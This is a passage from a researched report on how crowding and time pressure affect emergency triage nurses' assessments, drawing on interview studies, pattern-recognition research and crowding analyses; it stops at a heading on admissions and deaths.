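Lines also form for triage itself. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, an observer greeted every patient who arrived while all the triage stations were busy, which happened in 15.4% of 50,576 visits. *Waiting for Triage* (Houston, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) reports that 12.4% of the greeted patients waited more than 10 minutes when five or fewer new patients had arrived in the previous hour, compared with 68% when 16 or more had arrived. One patient waited 105 minutes. The triage scale cannot protect people in this line, because no nurse has yet applied it to them. A nurse therefore has a sound clinical reason to hurry, since the next person in line may be having a heart attack.

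*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) treats the question of how much the nurse should hurry mathematically. In its model, someone runs a series of imperfect tests to identify a customer's type while others wait. The best policy is to continue testing while the estimated probability of one type stays within a range, and to narrow that range as the line grows. With invented numbers, a nurse on a quiet day might keep asking questions until the chance of a dangerous condition fell below 2% or rose above 30%, and on a busy day might stop at 5% or 20%. Even a nurse who cares only about patients should therefore shorten assessments somewhat when the queue grows.

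People may, however, shorten their assessments too little when the queue grows. In the laboratory experiment described in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped gathering information too soon when the line was short and too late when it was long. This is evidence against the idea that a queue automatically makes people careless. But the participants were not working in a full department with colleagues asking for beds, and real triage nurses describe cutting a good deal from their assessments.

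### What nurses report

Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed 11 nurses from emergency departments across the United Kingdom for *Assessments Under Pressure*. Part of each interview used a fictional scenario in which a third patient arrives at a busy department while the nurse is still assessing the second. In the United States, Lisa Wolf and colleagues held focus groups with 26 emergency nurses for *Triaging the Emergency Department, Not the Patient*. The trade article *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* (2018) summarises that study and includes comments from Wolf. A Canadian team held three focus groups with 11 triage nurses while developing a questionnaire. The nurses brought up the pressures of the job themselves, and *Triage emergency nurse decision-making* (Reay, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports their comments as incidental findings.

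That makes 48 nurses in all, and none of the three studies measured whether the nurses' triage levels were right. The British nurses had volunteered, mostly through social media or an earlier survey, and Gorick and colleagues acknowledge that their answers may reflect what they believe more than what they do. Fournier and colleagues found a wide gap between the two when they asked triage nurses how often they used a pain-relief protocol with eligible patients. The median estimate was 75%, but the median in the records was 26.5%.

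*Triage nurses decision-making processes* (Gorick, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 qualitative studies and also found that the surroundings strongly affect how nurses decide. This makes it less likely that the 48 nurses were unusual, but we still cannot learn from a review of interviews how often nurses cut an assessment short or whether patients came to harm. The interviews are more useful for showing what kinds of change take place.

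"Faster triage" can refer to three different changes in the assessment. The nurse may gather less information, may weigh the same information differently, or may choose the level for a reason other than the patient's urgency. Any of these changes could lead the nurse to put the woman with the tight chest at level 3, and an auditor might not be able to tell from the records which one did.

### Gathering less information

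In quick-look triage, the nurse assigns a level from the patient's appearance and main complaint, without vital signs. The American nurses said this was pervasive. One British nurse with four years' triage experience described having to pick out the sickest by eye from a corridor full of people who all needed their vital signs taken. Others said they shortened their assessments to keep patients moving, and several worried that they were missing cues.

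With the ESI, a nurse who takes only a quick look skips point D, which is the check of heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation before settling on a level. This would make no difference to the woman with the tight chest, whose readings are all normal, but she would lose out if the nurse didn't ask about the previous two days and so never heard about her tiredness. If a patient with a serious infection looked well but had a heart rate of 130, the nurse would miss the measurement most likely to alert them.

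Some hospitals have made short assessments official. St Joseph's Regional Medical Center introduced "pivot triage", in which nurses identify the triage level from four pieces of information instead of eight, after its yearly volume rose from 130,700 patients to 140,800, according to *Pivot Nursing* (2016). Relias Media's *ED nurses revamp triage because of overcrowding* reports that the emergency department at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore was built for about 150 patients a day but sometimes saw more than 200. A first nurse there found out each patient's main complaint in under 60 seconds.

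Triage assessments can be short for reasons other than crowding. Many American departments use a "pull-to-full" system, in which staff collect less information at the door and take patients straight to treatment areas as places become free. If a clinician examines the patient a few minutes later, the nurse's first impression matters little. A short assessment is riskier when the department is full, because it may determine who waits for hours.

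Nurses may also stream patients, which means sending them to a particular part of the department or a set course of care. *Early Rooming Triage* describes a system in which a clerk and an experienced nurse talk briefly with each walk-in patient and choose an area for low, medium or high acuity. Some British departments stream patients before triage, and nurses who worked there told Gorick and colleagues that a decision based only on the main complaint can miss other relevant information about the patient.

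But streaming by complaint can also give staff information sooner. Patients at Johns Hopkins were waiting too long for ECGs and chest X-rays, so staff reorganised triage to start those tests while patients were still in the waiting room. A nurse learns more about a tight chest from an early ECG than from several extra questions. An early ECG is less useful for a patient whose heart attack presents as nausea, unless the nurse suspects a heart problem.

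Faster triage also doesn't always mean less time spent judging urgency. EP Monthly's *Has Triage Become an Intrusive Waste of Time?* summarises a 2011 survey in which emergency nurses estimated that triage took them 9 minutes per patient, compared with the 3 to 5 minutes thought necessary. Their departments also required them to record other things, such as skin and wound checks. *Making more nurses, one minute at a time* describes a project at a large British hospital that cut average triage time by 44%, partly by removing steps that did not serve the main purpose of triage. A hurried nurse who skips the same steps loses no information relevant to the triage level.

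Assessments may also get shorter because the nurse has other work. The British nurses said they moved patients around the department, watched over the waiting room and sometimes gave infusions or personal care. In the queue at the start of this section, a nurse who loses 10 minutes of every hour to these jobs can complete ten 5-minute assessments instead of twelve. With 10 patients arriving each hour, the line would keep growing. Taking those jobs away would help as much as shortening every assessment from 6 minutes to 5.

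### Weighing the same information differently

A nurse may hear the woman's whole story on a busy day and still assign a different level than on a quiet one, because the nurse has raised the threshold. With three people in the waiting room, an hour of tightness and two days of fatigue may be enough for level 2. With thirty, the nurse may require sweating or arm pain as well.

The interviews contain less direct evidence of this, perhaps because nurses find it harder to notice. The Canadian nurses did describe what Reay and colleagues call "intra-Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale" triaging when patient numbers fluctuated. The term appears to mean ranking patients who share a level. Nurses have to do something like this when most patients fall into one level, as they did at Kaiser. The danger is that comparing patients also starts to affect which level a nurse assigns. The woman looks well beside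 a grey, sweating man, but his condition doesn't change the risk to her heart.

Pressure can also lower the threshold. Nurses in the British study said that when they were uncertain, they did extra testing or assigned a more urgent level than the patient needed, because this eased their own anxiety. Some also considered what might happen during a long wait. One said he would closely monitor even a stable patient with chest pain, since chest pain can change. By that reasoning, a nurse might rate the woman as more urgent when the department is full, because she would wait longer for a doctor.

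Both responses are plausible, and nurses in the same department could react in opposite ways. Undertriage would then rise for some nurses and fall for others, while the department's average might barely change. Interviews cannot show which response is more common.

Tiredness is a different problem from a higher or lower threshold, because a tired nurse may become worse at telling urgent patients from the rest, even when she has all the facts. The British nurses said that as a shift went on without rest, they were more likely to doubt their decisions or miss important cues. Reay and colleagues report that Canadian nurses spoke of "triage fatigue".

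### Choosing a level to keep patients moving

Sometimes the nurse knows which level fits the patient and records another. The American nurses described using the triage system to fix problems with patient flow. As Wolf put it, they "triaged the emergency department" instead of assigning an accurate level to the patient. Gorick and colleagues found that when nurses shortened their assessments, they considered the department's capacity as much as the patient's condition.

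Some observational evidence supports this as well. *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* mentions a 2010 study in which Wolf watched nurses at work and found that they based triage levels on how many patients were in the department and which clinicians were on that shift. Because this came from observation, it supports the focus group findings better than more interviews would, although Wolf led both studies.

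A nurse may choose a less urgent level to help the patient. At the hospital that Batt and Terwiesch studied, patients at levels 4 and 5 could go to a separate fast track with its own rooms and nurse practitioners, where the average wait was 1.1 hours, compared with 1.6 in the main department. A nurse might reasonably think that a borderline level 3 patient would be seen sooner at level 4. But the fast track was equipped for simpler problems, so a serious illness might take longer to find there.

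If the nurse considers the woman a level 2 patient but writes level 3 because there is no bed, colleagues can no longer see the nurse's judgment in the triage level, and the staff inside have no reason to look at her first when a bed becomes free. The Emergency Nurses Association's rule is that a shortage of beds must not change the level. Under that rule she stays at level 2 and still waits, but everyone can see that a high-risk patient is waiting.

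Such levels also distort research on accuracy. Anyone reading the record later would see that a patient who needed level 2 was given level 3, and would probably conclude that the nurse had misjudged her. More training in recognising heart disease would not help, because the nurse had recognised the danger. Some of the undertriage in the large record studies may have arisen this way, but the records contain only the level the nurse entered, so nobody can tell how much.

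### Experience or pressure?

Nurses also rely more on pattern recognition as they gain experience, which is easy to confuse with the effect of a long queue. In the British study, less experienced nurses usually worked through an assessment step by step, starting with general observations and then using a scoring system or triage algorithm. More experienced nurses took in the patient's appearance, behaviour and story together. One nurse with 11 years in triage said a course teaches nurses to categorise patients, but competence depends on gut feeling.

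The experienced nurses used intuition to start an assessment and then checked it with more questions, measurements or observation, because they knew that appearances can mislead. They often looked further into a finding than their junior colleagues did. Less experienced nurses tended to enter a slightly low blood pressure into the scoring system and accept the result, while a more experienced nurse would ask the patient whether that reading was normal for them, as it may be for someone who is very fit or on dialysis.

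An experienced nurse might first think that the woman with the tight chest looks anxious, then ask about her week, hear about the tiredness and order an ECG. On a crowded shift, the same nurse might have the same first thought and immediately write down level 3. Both assessments begin with pattern recognition, but only the first includes steps that could correct a wrong impression. How far a nurse can trust an unchecked impression depends on how people learn to recognise patterns.

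The interviews cannot fully separate the effects of experience from those of pressure. Gorick and colleagues compared six nurses who had worked in triage for more than three years with five who had worked in it for three years or less. They did not follow the same nurses over time or compare what each one did on quiet and busy shifts. The senior nurses had spent years in crowded departments, so some of what looks like expertise may be habits they formed under pressure.

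Inexperience and pressure can also occur together. Nurses in the British study described current triage training as brief and designed to get staff working alone as soon as possible. One nurse with a year's experience had expected her training day to cover warning signs and misleading symptoms, but said it taught her only how to use the computer system. If a short-staffed department puts such a nurse at the desk, she has to make quick-look decisions with few earlier cases for comparison.

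## How does pattern recognition work, and when can it be trusted?

One detailed account of how experienced people recognise types comes from firefighting, where commanders, like triage nurses, decide within minutes on incomplete information.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult fires. They had expected commanders to cope with time pressure by comparing only two options. But they examined 156 points where a commander could have acted differently, and found signs of such a comparison in fewer than 12%. In more than 80%, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. The commanders themselves said they were simply following procedures, according to an account on the USDA Forest Service website.

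The interviews relied on commanders' memories of unusual fires. The commanders rarely felt they had chosen between options, so the researchers often had to work out the alternatives themselves. We can learn from the interviews how experienced people decide quickly, but not how often they are wrong.

### From cue to action

Klein's account is called the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a grey, sweating man walks up to the triage desk with a fist against his chest. The nurse notices these cues and matches them to a type, "heart attack". According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), people usually match a situation to a general prototype, not to one remembered case.

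Once the nurse has recognised the type, she knows what to look at next, what to aim for, what usually happens and what to do. She expects the man's ECG to be abnormal, and the usual action is to assign level 2 and get the ECG at once. If something does not fit, she reconsiders and looks for more information. She may also imagine how the plan would go before she acts on it. If no bed is free, for example, she may change the plan so that someone stays with him.

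Checking for what does not fit matters most when the first match is wrong. Suppose the nurse looks at the woman with the tight chest and thinks "anxious". The nurse has two reasons to look again. An anxious patient might well breathe fast, but this woman takes a normal 16 breaths a minute, and anxiety does not readily explain her two days of tiredness.

In *Exploring Factors Affecting the Emergency Specialists' Decision-Making in Case of Emergencies*, emergency specialists said that comparing patients with earlier ones helped them detect danger. Some added that experience made them suspect serious problems in patients who had no obvious ones.

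Clinicians cannot always name the cues they use. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Emergency clinicians may also use many cues. For *Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity*, an expert panel listed 46 factors that might contribute to a first impression of how ill a patient is.

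### Two kinds of reasoning, or one?

Many psychologists attribute the quick match to System 1 thinking, which is automatic and almost effortless. They attribute the slower check to System 2, which is deliberate and takes attention, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. Checking one's own judgement belongs to System 2, and Kahneman and Klein note that other demanding tasks interfere with it. A triage nurse who is also watching the waiting room may therefore still recognise types but be less able to notice her mistakes.

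Croskerry (2009), a professor of emergency medicine, divides diagnostic reasoning in a similar way. In his account, clinicians who reason analytically test hypotheses and make deductions, sometimes by following an algorithm, a branching series of unambiguous questions. The ESI's decision points closely resemble such an algorithm, but a nurse who follows them can still answer the question at point B by intuition.

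Some researchers reject a strict division between fast and slow reasoning. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that both produce errors, and that the cause is a lack of the right knowledge. On this view, whether a clinician thinks fast or slowly depends on what knowledge comes to mind. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, apply the argument to training. They say that research on diagnosis does not support the common advice that emergency residents (doctors in specialist training) correct their biases by switching to analytic reasoning. Norman also co-wrote that paper, so the two papers are not independent.

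The two views imply different remedies. If a nurse does not know that a woman having a heart attack may complain mainly of fatigue, more time to think will not help, but training might. Lack of knowledge cannot explain every error. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. They surely knew enough arithmetic, but did not check their first answer.

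The puzzle is designed to mislead, and a nurse can't check whether a patient is safe as quickly as someone can check an answer to the puzzle. A hurried nurse also can't use medical knowledge or careful reasoning to recover a fact she never asked about, such as the woman's two days of tiredness.

### When experience produces skill

Klein had studied experts whose intuitions worked, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

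The two men expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably connected with what happens later. Second, the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, because there are probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and commanders soon find out whether it does. Stock traders can't meet the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

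Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under such conditions. The cues need not be perfect. Poker players can become skilled even though a good bet often loses, because good bets win more often in the long run.

Feeling certain is not a substitute for either condition. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when their information forms a consistent story, even if the information is poor. "Worried woman, normal readings, nothing wrong" is a consistent story. To judge whether the nurse's intuition is reliable, we have to look at the task and at what the nurse has had the chance to learn.

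Pattern recognition can be more reliable for some tasks than for others within the same job. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise in some professions and poor performance in others, with nurses and physicians in both groups. A triage nurse may be very good at recognising one dangerous condition and poor at recognising another.

### Does triage meet the two conditions?

Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a field with fairly valid cues, and triage nurses have such cues for some emergencies. They can see failing circulation and laboured breathing from across a room. But the Kaiser study of delays showed that patients with other conditions, such as bleeding around the brain, often don't report the typical complaint.

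Tiredness is a particularly vague sign. *Emergency department patients with weakness or fatigue* (Herzog, Jenny and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that triage tools often underestimate the urgency of patients with these complaints. It also cites studies in which doctors' ratings of how sick emergency patients were, from 0 (not sick at all) to 10 (extremely sick), predicted important outcomes. An experienced doctor's impression may therefore sometimes pick up danger that a triage tool misses.

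Triage does worse on feedback. The nurse hands the patient over within minutes, while the diagnosis may come hours or days later from staff in another part of the hospital. Unless a colleague mentions the case or the nurse looks up the record, she won't know whether she assigned the right triage level. Departments surely differ in how often nurses find out, but the triage process itself has no step for telling them.

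The outcomes that nurses do hear about are probably a biased sample. Everyone on the shift hears about a patient who collapses in the waiting room. But a woman who goes home after a long wait and has a heart attack the next day may be taken to another hospital, and the nurse who gave her level 3 may remember the case as a correct decision.

Nurses would learn slowly even if they were told every patient's outcome. A nurse whose results matched the Kaiser figures would find that 98.7% of the patients she had placed at levels 3 to 5 had needed no critical intervention. She would have good reason to feel competent, even though she had missed a third of the critical patients.

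Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which of his patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A milder version of this can happen in triage, because the triage level can influence the patient's care, and that care is later used to judge whether the level was right. Most of the emergency specialists quoted earlier used the triage level as evidence of how much danger a patient was in.

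Triage nurses have better opportunities to learn what dangerous illness looks like than to learn which patients are dangerously ill even though they look well. When a nurse raises the alarm about a patient who seems about to collapse, she usually finds out within minutes whether she was right. Her feeling that a patient is fine deserves less trust, because she may have been wrong many times without hearing of it.

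### How a rule can ignore information and still work

People who decide by recognition ignore much of the available information. People who use heuristics, which are decision rules based on only part of the information, do too. Whether this makes their decisions less accurate depends on what they leave out.

Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, describe a rural Michigan hospital where doctors had to send patients with suspected heart attacks to either the coronary care unit or an ordinary bed with heart monitoring. The doctors sent about 90% to the unit, but only 25% of the patients admitted there were having a heart attack. They did no better than chance at choosing the right patients. Wegwarth and colleagues attribute this to defensive medicine, since patients could sue for too little care but not for too much. That explains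 why the doctors sent so many patients to the unit, but not why they were so poor at telling which ones were having heart attacks.

Researchers offered the doctors the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a formula printed as a chart of about 50 probabilities. The doctor checks seven signs from the patient's history and ECG and reads off the chance of acute heart disease. Many doctors disliked its complexity. Lee Green and David Mehr then built a much simpler rule, called a fast-and-frugal tree. It asks at most three questions, and each question can end the decision:

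1. Does the ECG show a particular change in what is called the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary monitored bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of the remaining signs, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, the patient goes to the unit, and otherwise to the monitored bed.

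Readers can compare the two methods on invented patients using the chart printed in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997).

| Patient | Chance of acute heart disease on the chart | Decision by the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain is the main complaint; no ECG changes or heart history | 19% | monitored bed |
| Chest pain is the main complaint; earlier heart attack; no ECG changes | 27% | coronary care unit |
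| Chest pain, but not as the main complaint; earlier heart attack; uses nitroglycerin; abnormal T waves on the ECG | 47% | monitored bed |
| Chest pain is the main complaint; ST segment and T waves both abnormal; no heart history | 78% | coronary care unit |

The woman with the tight chest would be in the first row if her ECG were normal. The third row shows the drawback of such a simple tree. That patient has three warning signs and a higher risk than the patient in the second row, but the tree leaves out those signs because chest pain was not the main complaint.

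Despite such cases, Wegwarth and colleagues report that the tree sent a larger share of the real heart attacks to the unit than the chart did, with comparatively few false alarms. They attribute the chart's weaker performance to overfitting. A formula fitted to one group of patients also picks up chance features of that group, and a rule with fewer parts has fewer ways to do so. If nitroglycerin users in the original sample happened to be unusually ill, for example, the formula would give nitroglycerin use too much weight in other patients.

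Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. The instrument uses only seven signs, and researchers validated it on several thousand patients in New England, so chance should not have distorted it badly. Differences between New England and rural Michigan may matter more. The Michigan study was small, with 292 patients over four periods, most of whom were probably not having a heart attack. It supports the claim that a doctor can ignore a good deal of information without losing much accuracy better than it supports the claim that the tree is more accurate than the instrument.

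Similarly, in childhood pneumonia, a scoring system based on a child's age and duration of fever identified 75% of the cases caused by a particular bacterium as high risk. A decision tree based only on whether the child was over three and had been feverish for more than two days identified 72%.

Green and Mehr's trial tested the probability chart, not the tree. They gave residents the chart on pocket cards on alternate weeks, and the cards made no difference to where 89 patients went. Use of the coronary care unit had already fallen sharply at least six months before the trial began, after Green described the instrument at a departmental conference. During the trial, residents did as well as the instrument at its best, with or without the card. Green and Mehr suggest that the residents had learned which signs to look for.

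In *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, an editorial on the trial, Hagen (1997) points out that the residents received not only a single talk but also informal feedback on their chest-pain patients over several months. Someone had shown them valid cues and then told them how they were doing, which roughly meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how much the feedback contributed.

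The tree's success does not justify quick-look triage. Researchers chose its questions because the answers predict heart disease, and the first question requires an ECG. A hurried nurse skips whatever takes longest to find out, which may be the most useful fact about the patient. The tree's mistakes are also less dangerous, because even the patients it classes as low risk go to a bed with a heart monitor rather than the waiting room.

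### What a brief look can detect

*Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality*, a Danish study, tested first impressions in 6,383 admissions to the emergency department of Hillerød University Hospital between September and December 2013. Trained nurses sorted patients into four colours using the department's standard scale, which is based on vital signs and the main complaint. Straight afterwards, a phlebotomist, whose job is to draw blood, looked at the patient, asked for the main complaint if possible, and chose a colour without knowing the nurse's. None of the 20 phlebotomists, half of whom were medical students, had formal training in assessing patients.

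The phlebotomists' colours predicted death within 30 days better than the nurses' did. The AUC was 0.73 for the quick look and 0.62 for formal triage. Patients the nurses rated orange, the second most urgent colour, had 2.6 times the death rate of those they rated green. For the phlebotomists, the ratio was nearly 8. The phlebotomists put fewer patients in the top two colours (18%, against about 27%), yet those patients included more of the people who died. Their advantage therefore came from better discrimination between patients who died and those who survived, rather than from a lower threshold for urgent ratings.

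The two groups chose the same colour for about 38% of patients (calculated from the published figures), only slightly more than the roughly 34% expected by chance.

But death is a poor measure of urgency, as the end-of-life patients in Bonn showed, and a quick look may be especially good at spotting dying patients who don't need urgent care. The quick look also did better for the 58 patients who died within 48 hours, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Treatment also followed the nurses' colours, so if prompt care saved some patients they had rated urgent, their ratings would look worse than they were.

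The study also did not compare quick judgement with careful judgement. The scale largely determined the colour a nurse assigned, and she could raise it by one step but not lower it. The phlebotomists knew that their choices would not make anyone wait longer. Their success suggests that people who work around patients can learn to see severe illness, and that the Danish scale made poor use of what they see. It does not show that years of triage sharpen intuition, because the phlebotomists were not clinical experts.

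Doctors' first impressions did less well on a question closer to urgency. *"Sick" or "not-sick"* (Wiswell, Tsao and colleagues, 2013) gave emergency physicians and residents a patient's main complaint, vital signs, and details such as age and sex. They then predicted whether the patient would be admitted and judged whether the patient was "sick", meaning the illness could threaten life or limb. They made 266 assessments of 178 patients.

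| Quick judgement | Sensitivity | Specificity (share of the others correctly left unflagged) | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be admitted | 87.7% | 65.0% | 13 |
| Is sick | 66.2% | 88.4% | 15 |

Wiswell and colleagues conclude that the doctors predicted admission accurately but judged acuity with only limited accuracy. The odds ratios, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that the doctors discriminated about equally well on the two questions and set a higher threshold for calling someone sick. This comparison is only approximate because the two questions have different reference standards.

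When the doctors judged a patient "not sick", they were wrong about one time in seven (26 of 193 judgements, calculated from the published percentages). This error rate is the important figure for a patient sent to wait. Overall, 29% of patients were sick, so a "not sick" judgement only about halved the risk. The doctors already had the vital signs, and a nurse taking a quick look has less information. The study did not test whether a longer assessment would have done better.

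In both studies, the quick judgement had no effect on the patient's care. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports a trial in which a nurse's judgement did affect care. The new algorithm combined vital signs with a nurse's basic clinical assessment, and the researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to it or to the traditional scale. Short-term mortality was no worse under the new algorithm, within a margin of tolerance, and its triage levels predicted death better. This is stronger evidence for making a nurse's impression a formal part of triage, but the nurses in the trial still measured vital signs, which quick-look triage leaves out.

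## Does pressure make clinicians less accurate?

At one American hospital, nurses rated more patients as urgent when the department was busy, although we might expect nurses who shorten their assessments to miss more urgent patients.

*The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* (Chen et al., 2019) analysed 65,065 visits in 2012 to an academic emergency department in the southeastern United States, where nurses used the ESI. For each new arrival, the study counted the patients already in the department, including those in the waiting room. With each extra patient, the odds that the nurse would assign level 1 or 2 rose by 1.1%, after adjustment for the new arrival's age, sex, race and main complaint.

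### What 45 extra patients do to the triage level

An odds ratio of 1.011 looks negligible, but it applies again for every extra patient. About a tenth of patients arrived when the department held 25 people or fewer, and about a tenth when it held 70 or more. Going from 25 to 70 adds 45 patients, and

1.011^45 ≈ 1.64

Suppose a patient who arrives at a quiet time has a 10% chance of being assigned level 1 or 2. The odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. At a busy time the odds are 0.111 × 1.64, or 0.182, so the chance rises to 0.182 ÷ 1.182, or about 15%. Using the confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.009 to 1.012), the busy-time chance is about 14% to 16%. The relative increase is smaller for patients who are already likely to be assigned an urgent level. A 50% chance at the quiet time would become 62% at the busy one.

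Chen and colleagues report a similar result for one common group, white women aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain. Between the quiet and the busy time, their chance of being assigned level 1 or 2 rose by about half, and their chance of being assigned level 4 or 5 fell by about a quarter. The share at level 3 hardly changed, presumably because about as many patients moved up to level 3 as moved up from it.

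The study had no reference standard, so these results don't show whether the nurses became less accurate. Three different changes could produce the same rise. In the table, 1,000 invented patients arrive at a quiet time and 1,000 at a busy time. Nurses flag 100 of the first group as urgent and 154 of the second.

| | Urgent patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
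| Quiet time | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 17.0 |
| Busy time, if nurses lower their threshold | 65 of 100 | 89 of 900 | 16.9 |
| Busy time, if nurses flag more patients but discriminate less well | 50 of 100 | 104 of 900 | 7.7 |
| Busy time, if more of the patients are urgent | 111 of 222 | 43 of 778 | 17.1 |

If nurses lower their threshold, the 54 extra flags include 15 more urgent patients and 39 more false alarms. If they become worse at telling urgent patients from the rest, all 54 are false alarms. If the nurses haven't changed, the number of urgent patients must have more than doubled.

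A twofold difference between busy-time and quiet-time patients seems too large to be the explanation, given that Chen and colleagues adjusted for age and main complaint. A smaller difference could still explain part of the result, since they did not adjust for vital signs or arrival by ambulance. People with minor problems may also leave when the wait is long, and the researchers excluded patients who walked out. But they excluded only about 3% of visits in total, so this can't explain much.

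Chen and colleagues think that nurses under pressure err on the side of caution, which would mean a lower threshold for rating a patient as urgent. This fits with the British nurses' reports that they assigned a more urgent level when they were uncertain. It is the most likely of the three explanations, but the data would look the same if nurses under pressure had also become worse at distinguishing more urgent patients from less urgent ones.

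Not all hospitals show the same rise. In *Is a Prolonged Emergency Department Stay a Risk for Patient Safety?*, which covers 58,440 visits, 6.8% of patients who came at crowded times were at level 1 or 2, compared with 7.9% at other times. These are raw percentages, and fewer of the patients at crowded times came by ambulance (59% against 66%), so those patients may have been less ill.

An Australian study by Richardson (1998) found no relationship between how busy the department was and the triage levels. According to Chen and colleagues, it counted a weekday as busy if more than 140 patients came, so it put nearly identical days with 139 and 141 patients in different categories. Daily totals also miss a two-hour rush on an otherwise quiet day, when a nurse would feel the pressure. The study is therefore weak evidence that thresholds stay fixed, and it did not test discrimination.

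### A study with a reference standard

To find out whether pressure changes accuracy, researchers need to know how busy the department was and which triage level each patient should have had. Moon, Shim and colleagues (2019), in *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, had both for 1,267 adults who came to two Korean emergency departments on 20 randomly chosen days. Three nurses with 12 to 18 years of emergency experience read the triage nurse's notes and decided which of five levels was correct. They disagreed with the triage nurse in 186 cases (14.7%), judging 131 patients undertriaged and 55 overtriaged.

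On average, 7.55 patients per hour were arriving when the correctly triaged patients came in, compared with 7.35 for the mistriaged patients. Errors were, if anything, slightly more common in quieter hours, although chance could easily explain the difference. A confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.7 fewer arrivals per hour for the mistriaged patients to about 0.3 more. The mistriaged patients did not come in clearly busier hours, as they should have if rushes caused a large share of the errors.

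This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that pressure makes triage less accurate, but it has several gaps. Moon and colleagues compared arrivals only for all errors combined, not separately for undertriage and overtriage. If nurses lower their threshold for rating a patient urgent during a rush, they might undertriage five fewer patients and overtriage five more, leaving the total unchanged. The Korean result is therefore compatible with the American one.

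The experts also knew only what the triage nurse had written down. If a hurried nurse never learned that the woman with the tight chest had been tired, an expert reading the notes might well agree with level 3. So the study tested how nurses weighed the facts they had recorded, not whether they had gathered enough of them. The researchers left out 91 records that had too little information to judge, and hurried nurses may have written many of those.

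Crowding also differs from arrivals per hour. A department can be full of patients waiting for a ward bed while few new ones arrive. The triage nurse then has time for each new patient but nowhere to put them.

The largest group of errors, 64 of the 186, came from misapplying the pain scale. One nurse gave level 2 to a woman with stable vital signs and abdominal pain of 6 out of 10, although the Korean rule called for level 3. A nurse who misremembers that rule will make the same mistake when the department is quiet. The next largest group, 47 errors, came from misjudging the symptoms that accompanied the main complaint. A 70-year-old man with vague chest discomfort, sweating and nausea got level 3, but the experts thought he should have had level 2 and an immediate ECG. More time might have helped him, but only if the nurse had recognised what the sweating meant.

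The Swiss RemEDy study should fill some of these gaps, because its observers will watch triage as it happens while researchers record how full the department is.

### The same level but a different bed

Crowding can change what happens to a patient even when the triage level stays the same. In *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination*, O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues (2014) reviewed the records of 500 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath at two emergency departments of a Canadian teaching hospital. All were triaged at level 2 on the Canadian scale, and all eventually went home. The researchers counted a department as crowded when it held more than 1.5 patients per bed.

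Nurses sent 25.0% of these patients to the area without heart monitors when the department was crowded, compared with 16.3% when it was not. Crowding also raised the average wait to see a doctor from 76 minutes to 107. The Canadian scale recommends that a doctor see level 2 patients within 15 minutes.

The study included only level 2 patients, so it can't show whether crowding affected the level patients were assigned, and it isn't evidence of a different threshold or poorer discrimination. The nurses may have thought the monitored beds were full and that a doctor would reach the patient sooner in the unmonitored area. If so, they were mistaken about the wait, which during crowding averaged 132 minutes in the unmonitored area and 99 in the monitored one.

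Patients who came at crowded times did not return to the hospital more often in the next two weeks (9.3%, compared with 12.1% of other patients). This is only slightly reassuring, because O'Connor and colleagues had planned for twice as many return visits as they found, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also left out everyone the doctors admitted, who were probably the patients a long wait could harm most.

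### Admissions and deaths

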